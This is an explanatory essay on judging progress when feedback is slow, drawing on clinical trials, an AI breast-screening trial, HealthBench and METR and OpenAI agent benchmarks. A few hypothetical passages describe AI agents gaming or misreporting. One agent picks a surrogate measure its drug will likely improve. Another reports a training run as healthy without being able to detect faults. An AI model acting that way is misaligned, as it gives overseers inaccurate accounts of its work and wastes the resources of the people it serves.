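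A smaller trial had already shown a similar pattern. Cowley and colleagues ran it in 1980 but didn't publish it until 1993. They gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a related drug, lorcainide, and 47 a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine patients on the drug and one on placebo had died by the sixth week. Among the patients whose rhythm the researchers could still record that week, 2 of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe irregular rhythms. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against irregular rhythms. But they could record rhythms only in living patients, so this comparison left out anyone the drug had killed.

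The larger trial's result has limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it to kinds of heart disease the trial hadn't studied. A review of 348 patients with narrowed heart arteries later found no increase in deaths on flecainide. But the review used old records, and doctors may have given the drug to the patients they thought could tolerate it.

Early signs of progress in treating a patient can mislead. Some people with heart failure repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, and a bedside machine that adjusts their breathing greatly reduces these pauses. But in the SERVE-HF trial, patients with weak hearts who used the machine died of heart disease more often than those who didn't. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* examines patients' heart rhythms at night and suggests that dangerously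 fast rhythms may not explain the extra deaths, so the cause remains unclear.

Doctors long avoided beta-blockers in heart failure because the drugs weaken the heartbeat at first and patients can feel worse for weeks. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* counts their widespread use today among the unexpected results of clinical trials. In one of these trials, CIBIS-II (1999), 11.8% of patients on a beta-blocker died, compared with 17.3% on placebo, yet a doctor who judged the drug after two weeks might have stopped it.

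### Three results from one screening trial

A Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening shows how evidence on one question can arrive over several years. About 106,000 women had mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists read the images in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system scored each image for risk, and usually only the high-risk images went to two radiologists.

The first report, in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading work and found at least as many cancers as without it. In 2025, the full detection results showed that they had found more. Neither report could show whether the extra cancers mattered, because screening can also find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

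A better indication is the number of cancers that appear between one screening and the next, because those are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. Counting them takes about two years. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published that result in *The Lancet* in January:

| | With AI | Without AI |
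|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of false alarms was about the same in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the AI didn't make screening worse, and weak evidence that it reduced the number of missed cancers.

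Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so might have caused symptoms years later, and others may have been harmless. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind, and whether fewer women die.

### Ten years on a new drug

The developer of a new drug faces the same problem over a longer period. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, examined thousands of drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Drugs passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 52% of the time. They passed the second, which gives early evidence of whether a drug works, 28.9% of the time, and the large third stage 57.8% of the time. Regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs submitted to them. A drug entering the first stage therefore had a 7.9%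 chance of approval, and the successful drugs took 10.5 years on average.

A drug that has passed the first stage of trials has only a 15% chance of approval, compared with 52% for one that has passed the second. The company therefore learns the most from the second stage, but trials at that stage often rely on surrogate measures, because deaths and heart attacks are too rare to count in a few hundred patients over a few months. An agent running the programme could choose a surrogate that the drug is likely to improve. Its drugs would then pass the second stage more often but fail more often in the third, after the company had spent far more money.

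### Rubrics written by physicians

Much medical work has no single right answer, so testers ask physicians to describe what a good answer includes. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading responses to 5,000 conversations about health, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response might gain points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose.

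GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the answers. The researchers checked its grades on criteria that several physicians had also graded. In five of seven subject areas, it matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. This supports using the model as a grader, but it also means that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

Graders agree more when there is an established answer. In the earlier version of Microsoft's study, physicians and an AI judge both decided whether each diagnosis was correct. Their agreement was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians' diagnoses, where 1 is perfect agreement. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the AI judge had been too strict.

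When *HealthBench* came out in May 2025, the leading model, o3, scored 60% overall and 32% on the 1,000 hardest conversations. GPT-5 scored 46% on those hardest conversations in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced both o3 and GPT-5. In a separate experiment, physicians tried to improve the models' answers. Their revisions raised the rubric scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not those of answers from models released seven months later.

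*HealthBench* grades only the last reply in a conversation, so it can't show whether the advice worked. Google's *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) comes closer by following patients, played by actors, over several visits. In 100 scenarios, specialists compared the plans of AMIE, Google's medical AI, with those of 21 primary-care doctors. AMIE's plans were at least as good overall and more precise about treatments and tests.

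In any such scenario, however, someone has to decide how the patient responds to treatment, and that response is what a doctor treating a long illness most needs to find out. Google has since begun trying AMIE in real appointments, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026).

### What the patient wants, and what would have happened anyway

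A good result also depends on what the patient wants. The woman with heart failure might care most about singing in her choir and sleeping through the night. A higher dose of water tablets would ease her breathing and lower the hormone in her blood, but it would get her up several times a night. The higher dose is progress by the clinic's measurements, but she may reasonably prefer the lower one, and she may change her mind if her granddaughter announces a wedding for next summer. If she later refuses a treatment that might extend her life, her record will show that the treatment stopped early, which could mean either that her care failed or that she got what she wanted.

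Many patients get better without help. People tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so the next measurement is likely to be better whatever the doctor does. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with new back pain would recover within six weeks anyway, and an exercise plan from an AI agent raises that to 70. The agent will record 70 successes, though the plan caused only ten of them, and it can't tell from its records which ten.

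Harm can be just as hard to see. If a doctor had given flecainide or encainide to 40 patients like those in the arrhythmia trial, about three would have been likely to die within ten months, compared with one or two without the drugs. The doctor would probably have blamed the deaths on the patients' already damaged hearts, especially since every recording would have shown steadier heart rhythms.

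A trial with a placebo group can show whether a treatment works in general, but not whether it helped a particular person. For some chronic illnesses, a doctor can get a better idea by switching a patient between the drug and a placebo several times, without either of them knowing which one the patient is taking, and comparing how the patient feels. This works if the illness is stable and the drug acts and wears off quickly, as with some painkillers. It can't show whether a drug prevented a patient's heart attack, because the patient can't live through the same years both with and without the drug.

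## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to work that is slow to check?

In November 2026 an AI model helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. This doesn't mean a model could tell, six months into a project to make lidar cheaper, whether the project was going well. Some people who follow AI think models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and that judgement will lag wherever feedback is slow. Others think ease of checking is a matter of degree, and that the weaker areas are only a few years behind.

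### Why slow feedback might hold models back

The usual explanation for the lag is that developers train models on tasks a program can grade. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the gap, notes that this training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. It also describes a common argument about research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments. According to this argument, even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter. Only time and real-world results can, so model judges and simulated research are no substitute.

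In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) replies that the standard training methods still work when checking is slow, but take longer. He adds that models carry over some of what they learn from easily checked tasks to tasks that are harder to check.

How long it takes to collect results on slow-to-check work depends on whether the waiting can happen in parallel. A program that grades one proof a minute can grade 10,000 in a week. If it takes a year to find out whether a sensor sells, 10,000 companies could in theory each launch one and produce 10,000 results in that year. Nobody would pay for that, and a second round that used the lessons of the first would take another year. Developers can avoid some of the wait by using past projects with known outcomes, but those records cover only the choices people made.

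### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

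Horizons this long are indirect evidence that agents fix many of their own mistakes, at least when a failing test reveals them, because even a small rate of uncorrected errors would make most runs of that length fail.

The results were weaker on two tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. But it also gives METR's ratings, in which newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can be competent without being useful to METR. The ratings are the better guide because they show the change over time.

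In the other task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an improvement, but it can't be converted into a doubling time.

### Why OpenAI's agents do better at some jobs than others

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% result as stumbling on core software engineering.

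If ease of checking explained the difference, the order would probably be reversed. Tests can quickly show whether new serving code gives the same outputs as the old code and runs faster. An agent monitoring a training run may have to decide whether an odd bump in a curve is harmless, and the answer may not be clear for days.

Other explanations are possible. Serving code may involve unusual hardware and in-house systems that the models have rarely seen. Mistakes in monitoring may go unnoticed more often, because serving code has quick tests that expose failures. Monitoring could also be easy most of the time. If nothing is wrong in 80% of checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 80% of the time, even if it can't spot a fault.

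METR's older data also suggest that ease of checking isn't the whole explanation. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. A program could score all of these tasks, so something else made some of them harder than others.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple properties of tasks that would predict where agents do best. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, though its author mostly blames the data and the method. It also cites METR's speculation that agents do unusually well on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, because the tasks have "a precise, checkable specification" or because AI companies already train on similar tasks.

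These two explanations are hard to separate because companies train most on what they can check. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If practice matters most, OpenAI could improve its agents' serving code by collecting more tasks of that kind, whereas if easy checking matters most, practice will help less on work that nobody can grade quickly.

### Naam's comparison with real use

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents manage far shorter tasks in real use than on benchmarks. Naam compares their horizons, meaning the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times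 OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The benchmark horizons are themselves estimates. Naam converts each model's score on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon.

METR would expect some gap. Its original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and it found that agents do worse on messier work. METR also bases its task times on skilled people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would be faster. So an agent that can do a task that takes a newcomer eight hours may not be able to do one that takes an employee eight hours.

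The gap is much smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably around two and a half hours. METR's 27 hours is about 11 times that. If a newcomer needs three times as long as an OpenAI researcher, the gap shrinks to less than fourfold. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

One reason the gap could be so much larger at 80% is that some real requests are impossible, an objection that Naam's article also addresses. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done. The table shows what happens if some requests are impossible, for example because a file is missing:

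| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 6.0 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% or more | 5.5 hours or less | None |

A small change in the requests can therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon, even if the agent is just as capable as before. The failures still matter to the people who need the work. A good agent would recognise an impossible request and report it, but the judge in *OSWorld-Pro* often failed to recognise impossible subgoals.

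The ratio can also exaggerate the difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam's internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within the range where difficulty hardly changes. If real work follows the same pattern, a small improvement could raise OpenAI's figure to 30 minutes and reduce the 33-fold gap to about 13-fold.

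### Todd's evidence of wider progress

Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. His most relevant example is a test by Redwood Research, a non-profit, that compares models' scores with experts' scores on more than a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if the trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. That trend is consistent with METR's finding that models still do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

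Todd also cites a test of research taste, in which models design experiments to improve a result, such as how well a fine-tuned model does a particular task. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But these experiments produce a number fairly soon, so the test can't show whether a model would choose a problem worth years of work.

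The Remote Labor Index supports Todd's argument more broadly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

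This is strong evidence against the view that models improve only where a program can grade the answer. But work that is hard for a program to grade can still be quick for a person to judge, and the index measures this quickly judged kind of success. A client can decide within minutes whether a brochure is as good as a designer's, but it may take a year to learn whether the brochure brought in customers.

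Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. Full passes on Harvey's legal test rose from none for GPT-5.4 in March to about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November, but the scores come from different versions of the test, so changes to the test may explain part of the increase. Another example relies on one person's account. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026, but four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees had needed weeks or months to do.

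Todd also reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books brought in about 10% of revenue. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Neither result shows whether a model halfway through a novel can tell that the plot isn't working, because sales reflect what people will buy and the quiz used short passages that readers can judge in a minute.

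Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. People who emphasise feedback would expect a lag in these areas, so the disagreement is mainly about how large the lag is and whether it is growing.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam describes the gap as a ratio and Todd describes it as a delay. If the weaker area improves at the same rate as METR's tasks, the delay is

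months behind = 3.6 × log₂(ratio)

A 33-fold gap then means a delay of 18 months, and a 177-fold gap means 27 months. Naam's figures are compatible with Todd's estimate that harder-to-check work is a couple of years behind.

But if the weaker area takes twice as long to double, it will need three years to reach today's level on METR's tasks. By then the 33-fold gap will have grown to about a thousandfold. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how fast each area is improving.

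How fast AI models are improving at checkable tasks is better established than how skilled they are. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time of the models' time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

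METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly between fields. This supports Todd, but to measure a trend, researchers usually need something they can grade, so such comparisons probably leave out fields with slow feedback.

Evidence from real work is mixed. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's results on two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth over a longer period. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46%, so the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85. In METR's formula for time horizons, the growth in the horizon is

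(0.85/0.30)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, β is about 0.86. The horizon then grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, which means it doubled about every four months. That is close to METR's rate. The estimate is sensitive to β: it would be about three months if the 50% horizon were ten times the 80% horizon, and about six if it were three times.

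The researchers' choice of tasks may also have affected the results. They may have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those, which would exaggerate the improvement. Or they may have trusted newer agents with vaguer tasks, which would hide some of it. With only two dates to compare, it is hard to know which effect was larger.

### Doing the work and judging it midway

People often confuse the claim that a model does hard-to-check work well with the claim that it can tell partway through how well it is doing. Most of the evidence concerns only the first claim.

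Suppose two agents each succeed at 40% of their attempts at a ten-hour task. The first can't tell whether an attempt will succeed until the end, while the second can always tell after five hours. Both score 40% on a benchmark that allows only one attempt. If they can abandon an attempt and start another, the second agent averages only seven hours per attempt, because it stops 60% of them halfway. It therefore completes about 43% more tasks than the first in the same time. On a project that takes years and can't be repeated, a company could use the same skill to decide when to stop spending money.

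| Evidence | What it measures | What it shows about judging progress midway |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Finished tasks, mostly software | Agents probably notice and repair some mistakes |
| OpenAI's 46% | Finished research tasks | Very little |
| OpenAI's training-run checks | Monitoring of a process still under way | Agents can often follow a process that produces numbers |
| Remote Labor Index | Delivered freelance projects | Very little |
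| Redwood's test of arguments | Agreement with experts' scores | Models are getting better at judging ideas without a quick check |
| Test of research taste | Results for the computing power used | Agents may be making better use of early results |

OpenAI's figures are especially hard to interpret because people still do much of the judging. In September, OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. When a researcher drops an unpromising idea after two days, the agent doesn't have to recognise that it is unpromising, so the agent's success rate doesn't measure that skill.

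Skill at doing work and skill at judging it should improve together to some extent. A model that knows more about lasers will design better sensors and should also be better at spotting a bad design. But an agent can do excellent work and still misjudge how much remains, as the Claude agents did when they estimated "weeks" for a step in the Fermat proof that took about two hours. Training that rewards only the final result also gives a model little incentive to forecast accurately along the way.

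Redwood's test is the closest of these to judging a vague project, because no program can quickly check whether a philosophical argument is good. But the model in that test is given a complete argument. An agent halfway through the lidar project would have to judge its own unfinished work and predict how carmakers will respond to a sensor that doesn't exist yet.
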